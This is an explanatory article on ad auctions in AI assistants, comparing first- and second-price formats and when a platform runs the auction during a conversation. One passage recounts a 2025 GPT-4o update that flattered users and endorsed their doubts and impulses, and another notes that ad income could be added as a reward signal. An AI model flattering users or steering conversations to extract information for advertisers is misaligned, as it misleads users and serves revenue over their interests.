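# Advertising in AI assistants: auction format, ad timing and the incentives they create for how models converse

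## How does an ad auction work, and what does a conversation add to it?

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Many have a free version, and some of the companies that run them now sell advertising to help pay for it. These companies, or platforms, can sell ad space by auction, much as search engines do. Advertisers state what they would pay to reach a suitable user, and software picks a winner in a fraction of a second.

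A search engine usually picks ads based on a single query, but users tell an assistant a little more with every message. The platform can therefore choose an ad at the start, when it knows little, or wait until it knows more. *Ads in Conversations* (Banchio, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that which option the platform prefers depends on how the auction sets the price. If waiting is more profitable, the platform may have a reason to change how its assistant talks so that users reveal more, or reveal it sooner. Judging that concern requires knowing how ad auctions work and how companies shape an assistant's behaviour.

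### One sale from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they would like to go away for a week in May but don't know where. A beach resort and a hotel in the centre of an old city both want to reach people like this. Each has told the platform in advance what sort of user it is looking for and the most it will pay for a click on its ad, which is $4 for the resort and $3 for the city hotel. These standing bids apply to every suitable conversation until the advertiser changes them. The amounts are in line with OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, which recommends starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also leave the bidding to the platform's software, an option that OpenAI preselects for eligible new ad groups.

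Because the advertiser pays only for a click, the platform earns nothing from an ad that the user ignores. It therefore needs a second number for each ad, the click probability: the chance, as the platform estimates it, that this user will click this ad. Say that the estimates are 5% for the resort and 10% for the city hotel. The platform multiplies each bid by its click probability to get a quality-weighted bid:

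- resort: $4 × 0.05 = $0.20
- city hotel: $3 × 0.10 = $0.30

The quality-weighted bid is what the platform would expect to earn from showing the ad once if it charged the full bid for a click. The city hotel wins despite bidding less per click, because users are twice as likely to click its ad. The platform shows the ad, and the city hotel pays if the user clicks.

Search engines run similar auctions. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a man who searches for "pizza delivery". The system finds the ads whose keywords match the phrase, removes those that are ineligible (for instance, because they target another country) or too low in quality, and ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank. This score depends on the bid and the click probability, along with other factors such as the quality of the page behind the ad and the context of the search. As in the hotel example, an advertiser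 with a good ad can beat a higher bidder and pay less.

Platforms also sell ads in other ways, such as charging each time they show one. Payment per click matters most here because it ties the platform's income directly to how well it has guessed what the user wants.

### What the winner pays

So far nothing settles the price. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the city hotel pays $3 for a click. In a second-price auction the winner pays the least that would still have won, and the runner-up sets that amount. The resort's quality-weighted bid is 20 cents. With a click probability of 10%, the city hotel needs a bid of $2 to match it, because $2 × 0.10 = $0.20. It pays $2. In general:

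price per click = runner-up's bid × runner-up's click probability ÷ winner's click probability

In the first-price auction, the platform earns an average of 30 cents each time it shows the ad (10% of $3), which is the winner's quality-weighted bid. In the second-price auction, it earns an average of 20 cents (10% of $2), which is the runner-up's quality-weighted bid. The platform's income from a second-price auction therefore depends on having a strong runner-up.

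If the resort had not bid, the city hotel would have won the second-price auction and paid nothing. Platforms prevent this with a reserve price, the lowest bid they will accept. With a reserve of $2.50, the city hotel pays $2.50 for a click whether or not the resort bids. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example with five advertisers whose Ad Ranks are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, where an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results. The advertiser at 80 pays just enough to beat 50. The advertiser at 50 has no eligible rival below it, so it pays just enough to reach 40. According to *Ad Rank thresholds*, Google sets these minimums separately for each auction, and they can vary with the quality of the ad, the user's location and device, and the topic of the search. A reserve price can therefore already reflect some of what the platform knows about the user.

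Search advertising mostly uses second-price auctions. Google charges the minimum needed to beat the next ad, though it says a wide gap between two ads can raise the price. Display advertising, the banners and videos on other companies' sites and apps, has largely switched to first-price auctions. Google announced the switch for its Ad Manager service in *Simplifying programmatic* and completed it for AdSense in November 2021, but did not change its search auctions. ChatGPT uses a second-price auction for its ads.

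### What an advertiser should bid

The same advertiser should bid differently in the two formats. Suppose a click is worth $3 to the city hotel, after accounting for people who click but never book.

In a second-price auction, the hotel should bid $3, its true value for a click, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Against the resort's $4 bid, any hotel bid above $2 wins at a price of $2 per click. If the hotel bids $1.90, it loses a click that would have left it $1 better off. If the resort had bid $7, the hotel would have needed $3.50 to match it, so a hotel bid of $4 would have won clicks at a loss of 50 cents each. Whatever the resort bids, the hotel can't do better than bidding its true value, so it can choose its bid without knowing anything about the resort.

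The argument holds for a simple auction with one ad space, where bids affect only who wins. It weakens on a search page with several positions, where a lower bid may buy a lower position at a price that makes it the better deal. It can also fail if bid sizes influence when the platform runs the auction.

In a first-price auction, the hotel would gain nothing by bidding $3, because it would pay exactly what the click is worth. It has to bid less than its true value, a practice known as bid shading. How much less depends on what it expects its rivals to bid. Suppose the hotel thinks the resort is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $6. Since users are twice as likely to click the hotel's ad, the hotel wins whenever it bids more than half of what the resort bids. A bid of *b* dollars, up to $3, then wins with probability *b*/3 and leaves a gain of 3 − *b* on each click. The hotel wants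 to maximize (3 − *b*) × *b*/3, so it should bid $1.50, half its true value.

If a second resort just like the first joins the auction, the hotel has to beat both. Its probability of winning falls to (*b*/3)² and its best bid rises to $2, so more competition leads it to shade its bid less.

Economists call the amount of competition market thickness, which here means how many advertisers are still serious competitors when the platform runs the auction. A thin market reduces the platform's revenue in both formats. In a second-price auction, the price drops when the runner-up is weak or missing. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its full bid regardless of the competition, but advertisers who expect a thin market bid less.

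The comparison of 30 cents with 20 cents above doesn't show which format earns more, because it holds the bids fixed, and advertisers bid less when the winner pays its full bid. Under textbook conditions, this shading exactly cancels the advantage of charging the full bid, so the two formats earn the platform the same on average, a result known as revenue equivalence. It requires, among other things, that both auctions give the ad to the same advertiser. Banchio and colleagues apply it to two auctions that run at the same moment, but a platform that can choose when to run the auction may choose a different moment in each format.

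### How an assistant gets its manner

Unlike a search engine, which returns a list, an assistant converses, and the company that runs it can change how it does so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model responds to prompts, OpenAI scores the responses using a set of reward signals, and it adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The relative weight of the signals affects how the model turns out. Before a release, staff try the model, and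 OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. After a release, it can still edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. A small change at one of these points can matter a good deal. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update whose changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this and that the ratings had probably made it worse. The A/B test had looked good because the users in it liked the model. Advertising had no part in the episode, but a company can also measure its ad income and could take it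 into account at the same points, as a reward signal, in the written instructions, or as a figure that helps decide which version to release.

### What a conversation adds

The first message from the user with a free week in May gives the platform almost no information about what they want. The assistant suggests a few places and asks about money. In the second message, the user mentions a budget of $1,500 for two people, and in the third, they give their dates. In the fourth, they ask for a short flight. In the fifth, they say they spent their last holiday in museums and it was the best in years. In the sixth, they ask for a hotel within walking distance of everything. By then, the city hotel looks like a very good match and the resort like a poor one.

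The opposite result was also possible. Suppose half the people who open with this message turn out to want museums and the other half want to lie on a beach. The platform's estimates might then be as follows, using invented but consistent figures.

| When the platform estimates | Click probability, resort | Click probability, city hotel | Quality-weighted bid, resort ($4) | Quality-weighted bid, city hotel ($3) |
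|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one, any user | 5% | 10% | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Turn six, museum-goer | 1% | 18% | $0.04 | $0.54 |
| Turn six, beach-goer | 9% | 2% | $0.36 | $0.06 |

The estimates at turn one are the averages of the two cases below them, since the platform cannot yet tell the two kinds of user apart. If it chooses an ad then, it shows everyone the city hotel, and 10% of users click. If it holds back the choice until turn six, an approach called delayed ad selection, it can show the museum-goers the city hotel and the beach-goers the resort, and 13.5% click.

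In Banchio and colleagues' model, advertisers place their bids before the conversation begins and cannot change them during it. This is partly for speed and partly because a platform could hardly expect advertisers to follow each chat and revise their bids. The platform sees the bids, follows the conversation and runs the auction at whatever moment suits it, and advertisers have little means of checking when that was.

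Waiting improves the match but also changes the competition. At turn one, the two quality-weighted bids are 30 cents and 20 cents, so the resort is a serious rival. By turn six, if the user turns out to be a museum-goer, the bids are 54 cents and 4 cents.

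## Would a platform rather show an ad early or wait to learn more?

By the sixth message the platform knows far more about the user with a free week in May, but in a second-price auction it would earn less from them. The runner-up's quality-weighted bid, 20 cents at turn one, is now 4 cents if the user likes museums and 6 cents if they like beaches. Averaged over the two kinds of user, waiting cuts the platform's income from 20 cents to 5 cents each time it shows an ad. In a first-price auction with the same bids, waiting raises it from 30 cents to 45 cents. But advertisers who expect the platform to wait will bid differently from those who expect it to sell at once, so a fair comparison has to account for that.

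### Earlier theory on information in auctions

A seller often knows something about the goods that bidders don't, such as an expert's opinion of a painting. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) compared the policies such a seller could adopt, such as saying nothing or publishing only the good news, and found that publishing everything brings the highest average price. In a second-price auction, the runner-up's bid sets the price, and the runner-up bids as if the winner's estimate of the object were no higher than their own. Because the winner's estimate is actually higher, an honest appraisal is on average better news than the runner-up expected, and it raises their bid.

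Revealing more about the user raises revenue only if good news for one bidder is also good news for the others. Learning that a user likes museums, for example, makes the ad more valuable to a city hotel but less valuable to a resort. Chen, Nguyen and Shum (2026), in *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation*, studied a first-price auction between two bidders who may or may not want the same type of user. If they always do, revealing the user's type raises average revenue from 0.33 to 0.50, where a match is worth 1. If they want the same type only half the time, revealing it cuts revenue from 0.42 to 0.25, because a bidder who learns that it wants the user also knows that its rival may not. Board (2009), in *Revealing information in auctions*, named this the allocation effect.

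Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Online Advertising*, had a similar worry that finer ad targeting improves the match but splits one large market into many small ones with few bidders in each. They cite a press report that Facebook suggested a price of 54 to 71 cents a click for ads aimed at all Harvard graduates, but only 3 to 13 cents for ads aimed at Harvard economics majors. One remedy is conflation, or selling similar things as if they were identical, as grain merchants do with wheat of the same grade. A platform that picks an ad at turn one in effect conflates museum-goers with beach-goers. Dias de Sousa (2026) found that detailed consumer data improves matching in real-time ad auctions but makes the market thinner.

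Delay can also bring in more bidders. *Auction Timing and Market Thickness* (Chaves and Ichihashi, 2023) studies sellers who wait for this reason. For example, a web page that waits longer for ad exchanges to reply collects more bids but loads more slowly. In a conversation with an assistant, however, the bids are already in and no new advertisers arrive. Waiting can only remove competitors, much as a long inspection of a company's books leaves fewer interested buyers.

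### A model with two advertisers

Banchio and colleagues, who all held positions at Google Research, reduce the problem to two advertisers competing for a single ad space. Each ad is either a good match, which the user will click if it appears, or a bad match, which the user will never click. Each ad is a good match with probability *p*, independently of the other. At the start nobody, including the advertisers, knows which ads match, so both ads have a click probability of *p*. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but not what a click is worth to the other. The two values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

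Events happen in this order:

1. The platform announces whether it will run a first-price or a second-price auction.
2. Each advertiser submits a bid per click, which it can't change later.
3. The conversation begins, and the platform revises the click probability of each ad as the user talks.
4. At a moment of its choosing, the platform runs the auction and shows the winner's ad. The winner pays if the user clicks.

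The platform must use the auction format it promised, which advertisers may be able to confirm afterwards. But it cannot make a timing commitment, a binding promise about when the auction will take place, because advertisers can hardly check the timing.

The model allows almost any pattern of learning, provided that a long enough conversation would reveal the truth about both ads. In one version, the platform learns only from bad news. If a user says they can't stand beaches, the resort's click probability immediately drops to zero. As long as the user makes no such remark, each ad's click probability slowly rises towards 100%. Banchio and colleagues also give the example of someone who asks for running shoes and then adds that they run on trails, overpronate (their feet roll inwards) and are an intermediate runner. With each detail, the platform gets a better idea of the right shoe, and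 fewer shoe companies have a realistic chance of selling one.

The basic model has two advertisers and no reserve price. The user never leaves, so the platform loses nothing directly by waiting. Leaving out departures makes it easier to see the effect of the auction format alone. In a later model by Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian, users do leave, and the platform waits only until the value of showing an ad reaches a threshold, according to *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

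### Why the platform runs a second-price auction at once

With two advertisers, the runner-up's quality-weighted bid, which is what a second-price auction earns on average, is simply the smaller of the two.

The proof also relies on the fact that, although the platform's estimates of click probabilities will change as it learns, the expected change is zero. If the platform expected an estimate to rise on average, it would already have had reason to raise it. In the holiday example, the city hotel's 10% at turn one is the average of the 18% and the 2% that the platform might reach by turn six. Since the bids are fixed, the expected change in the quality-weighted bids is also zero.

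The two quality-weighted bids are A and B now and will be A′ and B′ at a later moment. If the platform waits until then, it will earn the smaller of A′ and B′.

- This amount is never more than A′. Since A′ is on average equal to A, the platform will earn at most A on average.
- It is also never more than B′, so the platform will earn at most B on average.
- The average income from waiting is therefore no more than A and no more than B, which means it is no more than the smaller of the two. But the smaller of A and B is exactly what the platform would earn by selling now.

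In symbols, with E for the average over everything the user might say:

E[min(A′, B′)] ≤ min(A, B)

The argument applies at every moment and to any pair of bids, so the platform can't do better than to run the auction as soon as the conversation begins. Waiting risks one of the ads turning out to be a bad match. The remaining advertiser would then have no rival and, without a reserve price, would pay nothing for the ad space.

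Advertisers can still safely bid their true values, because their bids have no influence on the timing.

The proof relies on having only two advertisers. With three or more, the runner-up's bid is no longer the smallest, so some information may be worth having. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) found that a seller in an ordinary second-price auction earns most by fully revealing low values, where competition is strong, and grouping high values together, where it is weak.

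### Why the platform holds back a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the platform's average income is the larger of the two quality-weighted bids. The same steps now lead to the opposite conclusion. The larger of A′ and B′ is never less than A′, so on average it is at least A. It is never less than B′ either, so on average it is at least B. Therefore:

E[max(A′, B′)] ≥ max(A, B)

Waiting can't lower the platform's average income, and raises it as long as the leading ad might turn out not to match while the other does. If the conversation rules out one ad, the platform still collects the other's full bid. After that, timing no longer affects its average income, and Banchio and colleagues assume that the platform keeps waiting. The platform therefore delays the auction until it knows which ads match.

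Neither proof requires the two matches to be independent, so both hold for the city hotel and the resort, where a user who suits one usually doesn't suit the other. This is why the holiday figures moved in opposite directions in the two formats when the bids were fixed.

### How advertisers bid when they expect a delay

Advertisers know the format, so they can work out when the platform will run the auction. In the first-price format, they expect the platform to wait until it knows which ads match, which changes what they should bid.

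An advertiser can ignore the possibility that its own ad is a bad match, because it would then pay nothing whatever it had bid. If its ad is a good match, its rival's ad may still be a bad one. This happens with probability 1 − *p*, and the advertiser then wins with any bid at all. With probability *p* the rival's ad is also a good match and the higher bid wins. An advertiser with value *v* therefore chooses its bid *b* to maximize

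[(1 − *p*) + *p* × (chance that the rival bids less than *b*)] × (*v* − *b*)

In an ordinary first-price auction, the chance of winning is just the chance that the rival bids less. The extra 1 − *p* makes a low bid much safer. If both advertisers follow the same rule, the best bid is

β(*v*) = ∫₀ᵛ *y* f(*y*) d*y* ÷ [(1 − *p*)/*p* + F(*v*)]

Here F(*v*) is the chance that the rival's value is below *v*, and f is its density. Without the term (1 − *p*)/*p*, the formula gives the bid in an ordinary first-price auction, which is the rival's average value given that it is below *v*. The extra term is the odds that the rival's ad is a bad match. Bids fall as this term rises from 0 when *p* is 1, so that every ad matches every user, to 1 when *p* is 1/2 and 9 when *p* is 1/10.

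If a click is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1 and *p* is 1/2, Banchio and colleagues' formula becomes *v*² ÷ (2 + 2*v*), and the ordinary first-price bid is half the advertiser's value. The bids below, calculated from these two formulas, show how far bids fall.

| Value of a click | Bid, second-price | Bid, ordinary first-price | Bid, first-price with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
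| $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.025 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.083 |
| $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.375 | $0.161 |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |

The last row is the easiest to check. Suppose the advertiser's ad is a good match. If the advertiser bids almost nothing, it still wins half the time, when the rival's ad is a bad match, so it gains about 50 cents on average. If it bids 50 cents, as it would in an ordinary first-price auction, it always wins but still gains only 50 cents. If it bids 25 cents, it also always wins, because no rival following the same rule bids more, and it gains 75 cents.

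Advertisers with lower values shade their bids by an even larger proportion. They would often lose to a well-matched rival anyway, so they win mostly when they have no competition, and a higher bid would only make those wins more expensive.

### Which format earns the platform more

The first-price auction finds better matches but attracts much lower bids. The lower bids turn out to matter more. Banchio and colleagues prove that, whatever the distribution of values,

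second-price revenue ÷ first-price revenue = 1/*p*

The proof uses a second-price auction that has to wait until the end of the conversation, which no platform in the model would choose to run. Advertisers would bid truthfully in it because their bids would not affect the timing, and the ad would go to whichever well-matched advertiser had the higher value. The delayed first-price auction gives the ad to the same advertiser at the same moment, so by revenue equivalence the two auctions earn the same on average. The platform would rather run its second-price auction at the start than at the end, so the second-price format must earn at least as much as the first-price one.

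On average, the platform earns 1/*p* times as much from a second-price auction at the start as from one that has to wait. In the auction that has to wait, the platform gets paid only if both ads are good matches, which has probability *p*². The winner then pays the lower of the two values. If only one ad is a good match, the price is zero. In the auction at the start, both ads have the same click probability, so the price per click is again the lower of the two values. But the platform gets paid whenever the user clicks the winner's ad, which has probability *p*, so the revenue ratio is *p*/*p*² = 1/*p*.

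If only one ad in ten is a good match, the second-price auction earns ten times as much, but the direction of this result is more informative than its size. The model assumes that users click every ad that suits them and no others. Real users ignore most ads, including ones that suit them, so a low click rate doesn't show that few users are good matches. Real click rates are therefore a poor estimate of *p*, and a click rate of 2% doesn't imply that an ad would earn fifty times as much under second price. In practice, a rival whose ad has become a poor match also still has a small chance of a click, which keeps the price above zero.

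When values are between $0 and $1 and *p* is 1/2, the lower of the two values averages 1/3 of a dollar. The second-price auction then earns 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of a dollar, and the first-price auction earns 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The other figures in the table are also averages per conversation, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Second-price auction, at the start | First-price auction, at the end |
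|---|---|---|
| Platform's revenue | 16.7 cents | 8.3 cents |
| Gain to the two advertisers together | 16.7 cents | 33.3 cents |
| Total value of clicks | 33.3 cents | 41.7 cents |
| Chance that the user sees a well-matched ad | 50% | 75% |

Waiting raises the total value of the clicks by a quarter, because the ad more often goes to someone who wants it. The advertisers keep all of this gain, and the platform earns only half of what it would have earned by showing the ad early. The advertisers' advantage comes from conversations where only one ad fits, because the winner gets a valuable click at a price it set knowing that its ad might be the only one that fits.

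The platform could avoid this loss if it could commit to when it runs the auction. If advertisers believed its promise to run a first-price auction at the start, they would bid half their value, as in any ordinary first-price auction with these values, and the platform would earn 16.7 cents, the same as with the second-price format. But once it had those bids, it could earn 20.8 cents by breaking the promise and waiting until it knew which ads matched. Without a binding commitment, advertisers would expect this and bid accordingly, and the platform would be back at 8.3 cents.

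A platform with a second-price auction doesn't need to promise that it will sell early, because selling early is most profitable whatever the advertisers have bid.

### What the user sees

When *p* is 1/2, there are four equally likely kinds of user: one who wants both products, one who wants only the first, one who wants only the second, and one who wants neither. An auction at the start gives the space to the higher bidder, whose product the user wants half the time. An auction at the end shows a well-matched ad to every user who wants at least one product, which is three of the four kinds, or 75% of the time. The 25-point difference comes from users who would see the higher bidder's ad in the early auction but would have clicked only the other one. If good matches are rarer, both figures are lower but waiting makes a larger relative difference. When *p* is 1/10, the chance of seeing a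 well-matched ad is 10% at the start and 19% at the end.

In a second-price auction, the user planning a week in May would see an ad straight after their first message, before they had mentioned museums or their budget. The ad would be for the city hotel even if they wanted a beach. In a first-price auction, they would see no ad until late in the conversation, when the platform would know their budget, their dates and how they spent their last holiday, and could show them a hotel they might book. The model doesn't account for the value of the user's attention or privacy, so it can't be used to work out which format they would prefer. Someone who dislikes irrelevant ads might be happy to wait, while someone who doesn't want an ad based on everything they have said might prefer the early one, even if it is for the wrong hotel.

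## Do these results survive more realistic conditions?

The results so far assume two advertisers, no reserve price and a user who never leaves. Under those assumptions, a platform sells immediately in a second-price auction, waits in a first-price auction, and earns more from the second-price auction. A well-chosen reserve price alone eliminates that revenue advantage, and adding a third advertiser can make a platform wait in a second-price auction too.

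### Reserve prices

A platform running a second-price auction sells early because the runner-up may drop out, which would reduce the price to zero. A reserve price reduces that loss because the platform still collects the reserve from the remaining bidder.

In a first-price auction, the reserve changes the bids but not the timing. The platform still collects the winner's full bid, so it still waits until it knows which ads match. But an advertiser can no longer win with a bid near zero when its rival is a bad match. In the earlier example, where a click is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1 and each ad matches half of users, the best reserve is 50 cents. An advertiser who values a click at $1 bids 25 cents without the reserve and about 56 cents with it. For one who values a click at 75 cents, the bid rises from 16 cents to 52 cents. Banchio and colleagues prove that a first-price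 auction with the best reserve earns the platform as much as any selling procedure could, even one with a binding promise about timing.

For a second-price auction, the answer depends on how the bids compare with the reserve. Suppose that both bids exceed it, both ads have the same click probability, and the platform learns only from bad news. Say that the next message carries a 1% chance, for each ad, of showing that it is a bad match, in which case it drops out. An ad that survives becomes about 1% more likely to get a click, because the platform's estimate can't change on average. The effects of waiting for one more message are then:

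- The higher click probability adds about 1% of the runner-up's bid.
- There is about a 2% chance that one of the two ads drops out, and the price per click then falls from the runner-up's bid to the reserve.

The platform earns more by waiting if the runner-up's bid is less than twice the reserve. If both bids exceed twice the reserve, the platform sells at once. This condition does not depend on the click probability, so the answer is the same at every point in the conversation. With no reserve, the platform never gains by waiting, as in the base model.

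In the example, no click is worth more than $1, which is twice the reserve. The second-price platform therefore waits too, and advertisers can safely bid their true values. The table gives the average revenue per conversation. By revenue equivalence, each figure holds for both formats if advertisers know when the auction will take place.

| | Auction at the start | Auction at the end |
|---|---|---|
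| No reserve | 8/48 of a dollar (16.7 cents) | 4/48 (8.3 cents) |
| Reserve of 50 cents | 10/48 (20.8 cents) | 11/48 (22.9 cents) |

The bottom row follows from the textbook result that a seller with a 50-cent reserve earns an average of 5/12 of a dollar from two such bidders and 1/4 of a dollar from one. At the start of the conversation, both advertisers compete but only half of users click, so the platform earns 1/2 × 5/12 = 10/48 of a dollar. At the end, both ads match a quarter of the time and exactly one matches half of the time, so the platform earns 1/4 × 5/12 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 11/48 of a dollar.

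With the reserve price that maximizes its revenue, the platform waits in both formats and earns about 22.9 cents (11/48 of a dollar) from either, so second price no longer earns more than first price. The extra revenue comes from advertisers, whose combined gain under first price falls from 33.3 cents to 10.4 cents. Users also see fewer ads. A well-matched ad reaches 44% of them instead of 75%, because the platform shows no ad unless a matching advertiser values a click at 50 cents or more.

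The tie depends on values being spread evenly up to a maximum of exactly twice the reserve. If a few advertisers value clicks far more than the rest, both bids will exceed that level in some auctions. For example, if values follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1, the best reserve is also $1. About 13.5% of advertisers then value a click at more than $2, and in 1.8% of auctions both advertisers do.

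Although these cases are rare, they give advertisers a reason to bid below their true value. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $2.10 and its rival bids $3. If the advertiser bids $2.10, the platform sells at once and the rival wins. If the advertiser bids $1.95, the platform waits, and the rival may drop out. The advertiser can then win a click for $1 and gain $1.10. But advertisers can't all settle on bids below $2, because one with a very high value could then outbid the others without triggering an early sale. Banchio and colleagues conclude that for some distributions, no reserve price lets a second-price auction match the best first-price one. They don't work out how advertisers would bid, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

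All this assumes that the platform knows how advertisers' values are distributed and sets its reserve accordingly. If it sets a reserve of only 10 cents in the uniform example, both truthful bids exceed twice the reserve 64% of the time, and most of the incentive to sell early remains.

### More than two advertisers

A third advertiser limits how far the price can fall, much as a reserve does. Suppose three ads have the same click probability and the same 1% chance of dropping out with the next message. Waiting again adds about 1% of the second bid. If the lowest bidder drops out, the price stays the same. If either of the other two drops out, the price falls from the second bid to the third. The platform therefore waits if the second bid is less than twice the third. It waits with bids of $4, $3 and $2, but sells at once if the lowest bid is $1 instead.

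In slides from an October 2024 talk, Banchio and colleagues say that, as a general rule, a platform running a second-price auction with many advertisers sells once only two ads remain, which returns it to the base model. Their three-bidder result shows, however, that uneven bids can bring the sale forward. The finding that second-price auctions happen without delay holds only for two bidders. Part of the contrast in timing survives, because the second-price auction still never takes place later than the first-price one.

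The revenue at stake can be large. The table gives average second-price revenue as a share of the bid, assuming that every advertiser bids the same amount and each ad matches one user in ten.

| Advertisers | Sell at once | Sell once two ads remain | Wait for full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 26% |

An immediate sale earns the bid whenever the user clicks, which happens 10% of the time regardless of the number of advertisers. A platform that waits for full information earns the bid only if at least two ads match, because a single match has no competing bid to set the price. With ten advertisers, the probability of at least two matches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. The platform does better by stopping when two ads remain. If exactly one of the ten ads matches, it is one of those two,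 so the platform has an even chance of showing it while a competing bid still sets the price. The probability of exactly one match is 39%, so stopping early adds half of that, or about 19 percentage points.

Assuming equal bids usually overstates the benefit of waiting. If the ten advertisers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, waiting for full information raises revenue only from 8.2 cents to 10.1 cents, because the second-best matching advertiser may value the click very little.

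Banchio and colleagues infer that a second-price auction also earns more than a first-price auction with three or more advertisers and no reserve. The argument is weaker than with two advertisers, because the timing of the ad now depends on the bids. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $3 and the other bids are $4 and $1.40. If it bids $3, it gets nothing, because the platform sells at once to the highest bidder. If it bids $2.75, the platform waits, and the advertiser can win at $1.40 if the $4 bidder drops out first. The revenue ranking may well hold, but the proof relies on truthful bidding, which is no longer always an advertiser's best strategy.

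Research on ad targeting also finds that whether more information raises revenue depends on the number of bidders. Ganuza (2004), in *Ignorance Promotes Competition*, found that a seller reveals less information than would be efficient, but reveals more as the number of bidders grows. Hummel and McAfee (2015), in *When Does Improved Targeting Increase Revenue?*, give thresholds for second-price auctions. They compare advertisers who know only their average value for a user with advertisers who know their exact value. Better targeting lowers revenue with two bidders and raises it with four or more, provided that all the values come from the same distribution and very high ones are not too common. With three bidders, it can raise or lower revenue. Reserve prices make almost no difference to these results. If some bidders are stronger than others, better targeting still raises revenue as long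 as the most frequent winner wins less than 30.4% of the time.

This is because the runner-up bids an average value without targeting, but the second-highest actual value with it. With two bidders, that is the lower value and so below average, but with four it is normally above average. The allocation effect that Board described, in which information changes who wins, therefore does less damage when close rivals remain.

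Four advertisers may be too few in a conversation, though. Hummel and McAfee's condition on high values fails if most ads are worthless to a given user and a few are valuable. With equal bids, full information then beats an immediate sale only with at least six advertisers if one ad in ten matches, and at least sixteen if one in a hundred does. An assistant can start to gain from waiting with far fewer, because it can stop before it has learned everything, while two advertisers are still competing.

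### Using only part of what the platform knows

So far, the platform has ranked ads by its best estimate of each ad's click probability. It could instead learn a great deal about these probabilities but use coarser estimates in the auction. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a platform could gain this way. The paper requires the estimates to be calibrated, so that ads with an estimate of 75% get clicks 75% of the time.

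In one example, two advertisers each value a click at $1, and each ad is equally likely to have a click probability of 50% or 100%. If the platform knows only these odds, it estimates 75% for both ads and earns 75 cents on average. If it uses the true probabilities, it always picks the better ad but earns an average of only 62.5 cents, because the price falls to 50 cents whenever the two ads differ.

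The platform can get both the better match and the higher price by giving each ad an estimate just above or just below 75%. When the ads differ, the better one gets the slightly higher estimate and wins, but the estimates are so close that it pays nearly its full bid. To keep the estimates right on average, the platform usually gives both ads the lower estimate when they are excellent and the higher estimate when they are mediocre. Average revenue rises to almost 87.5 cents, which is the entire value of the clicks.

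A platform that could do this would have much less reason to sell early in a second-price auction, because it could wait, find the best match and still charge as if the competition were close. But Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues assume that the platform knows exactly what each advertiser would pay, whereas in Banchio and colleagues' model it has to rely on bids. Advertisers who suspected such a scheme would have good reason to bid less.

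### Users who leave

If a user gets an answer and closes the app before the platform has chosen an ad, the platform earns nothing. Banchio and colleagues add this risk to the two-advertiser model without a reserve. Users leave at a rate *r*, and the conversation reveals a badly matched ad at a rate λ. If *r*/λ is 0.1 and a bad match takes an average of one message to become apparent, the average user stays for ten messages.

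The risk of losing the user doesn't change the result under a second-price auction, because the platform already wanted to sell immediately and the risk gives it one more reason to do so.

Under first price, it now has something to lose by waiting. Let *b*₁ be the higher bid, *b*₂ the lower bid and *m* the click probability that both ads share as long as there has been no bad news. Over a short time *t*:

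- The user leaves with probability *rt*, which costs the platform the *mb*₁ it could have earned by selling now.
- The leading ad drops out with probability λ(1 − *m*)*t*. The platform can then show the other ad, worth *mb*₂, instead of one that nobody would click.

The platform should keep waiting while the expected gain from switching ads exceeds the expected loss from departures, or λ(1 − *m*)*b*₂ > *rb*₁. It therefore runs the auction when the click probability reaches

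*m* = 1 − (*r*/λ) × (*b*₁/*b*₂)

If this is below the starting probability *p*, it sells at once. It also sells as soon as either ad drops out, because there is nothing useful left to learn.

The time this takes follows from how the estimate rises. Without bad news, the odds that an ad matches grow by a factor of e^(λ*t*). Going from *p* to *m* therefore takes

*t* = (1/λ) × [ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

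The formula printed in *Ads in Conversations* omits the last term, so it appears to be correct only when *p* is 1/2, which makes that term zero. For lower values of *p*, the true wait is longer than the formula gives. The table measures time in messages and assumes that *r*/λ is 0.1 and that a bad match becomes apparent after one message on average.

| Higher bid ÷ lower bid | Click probability at which the platform sells | Wait if *p* = 1/2 | Wait if *p* = 1/10 |
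|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.2 messages | 4.4 messages |
| 2 | 80% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 50% | none | 2.2 |
| 10 | sells at once | none | none |

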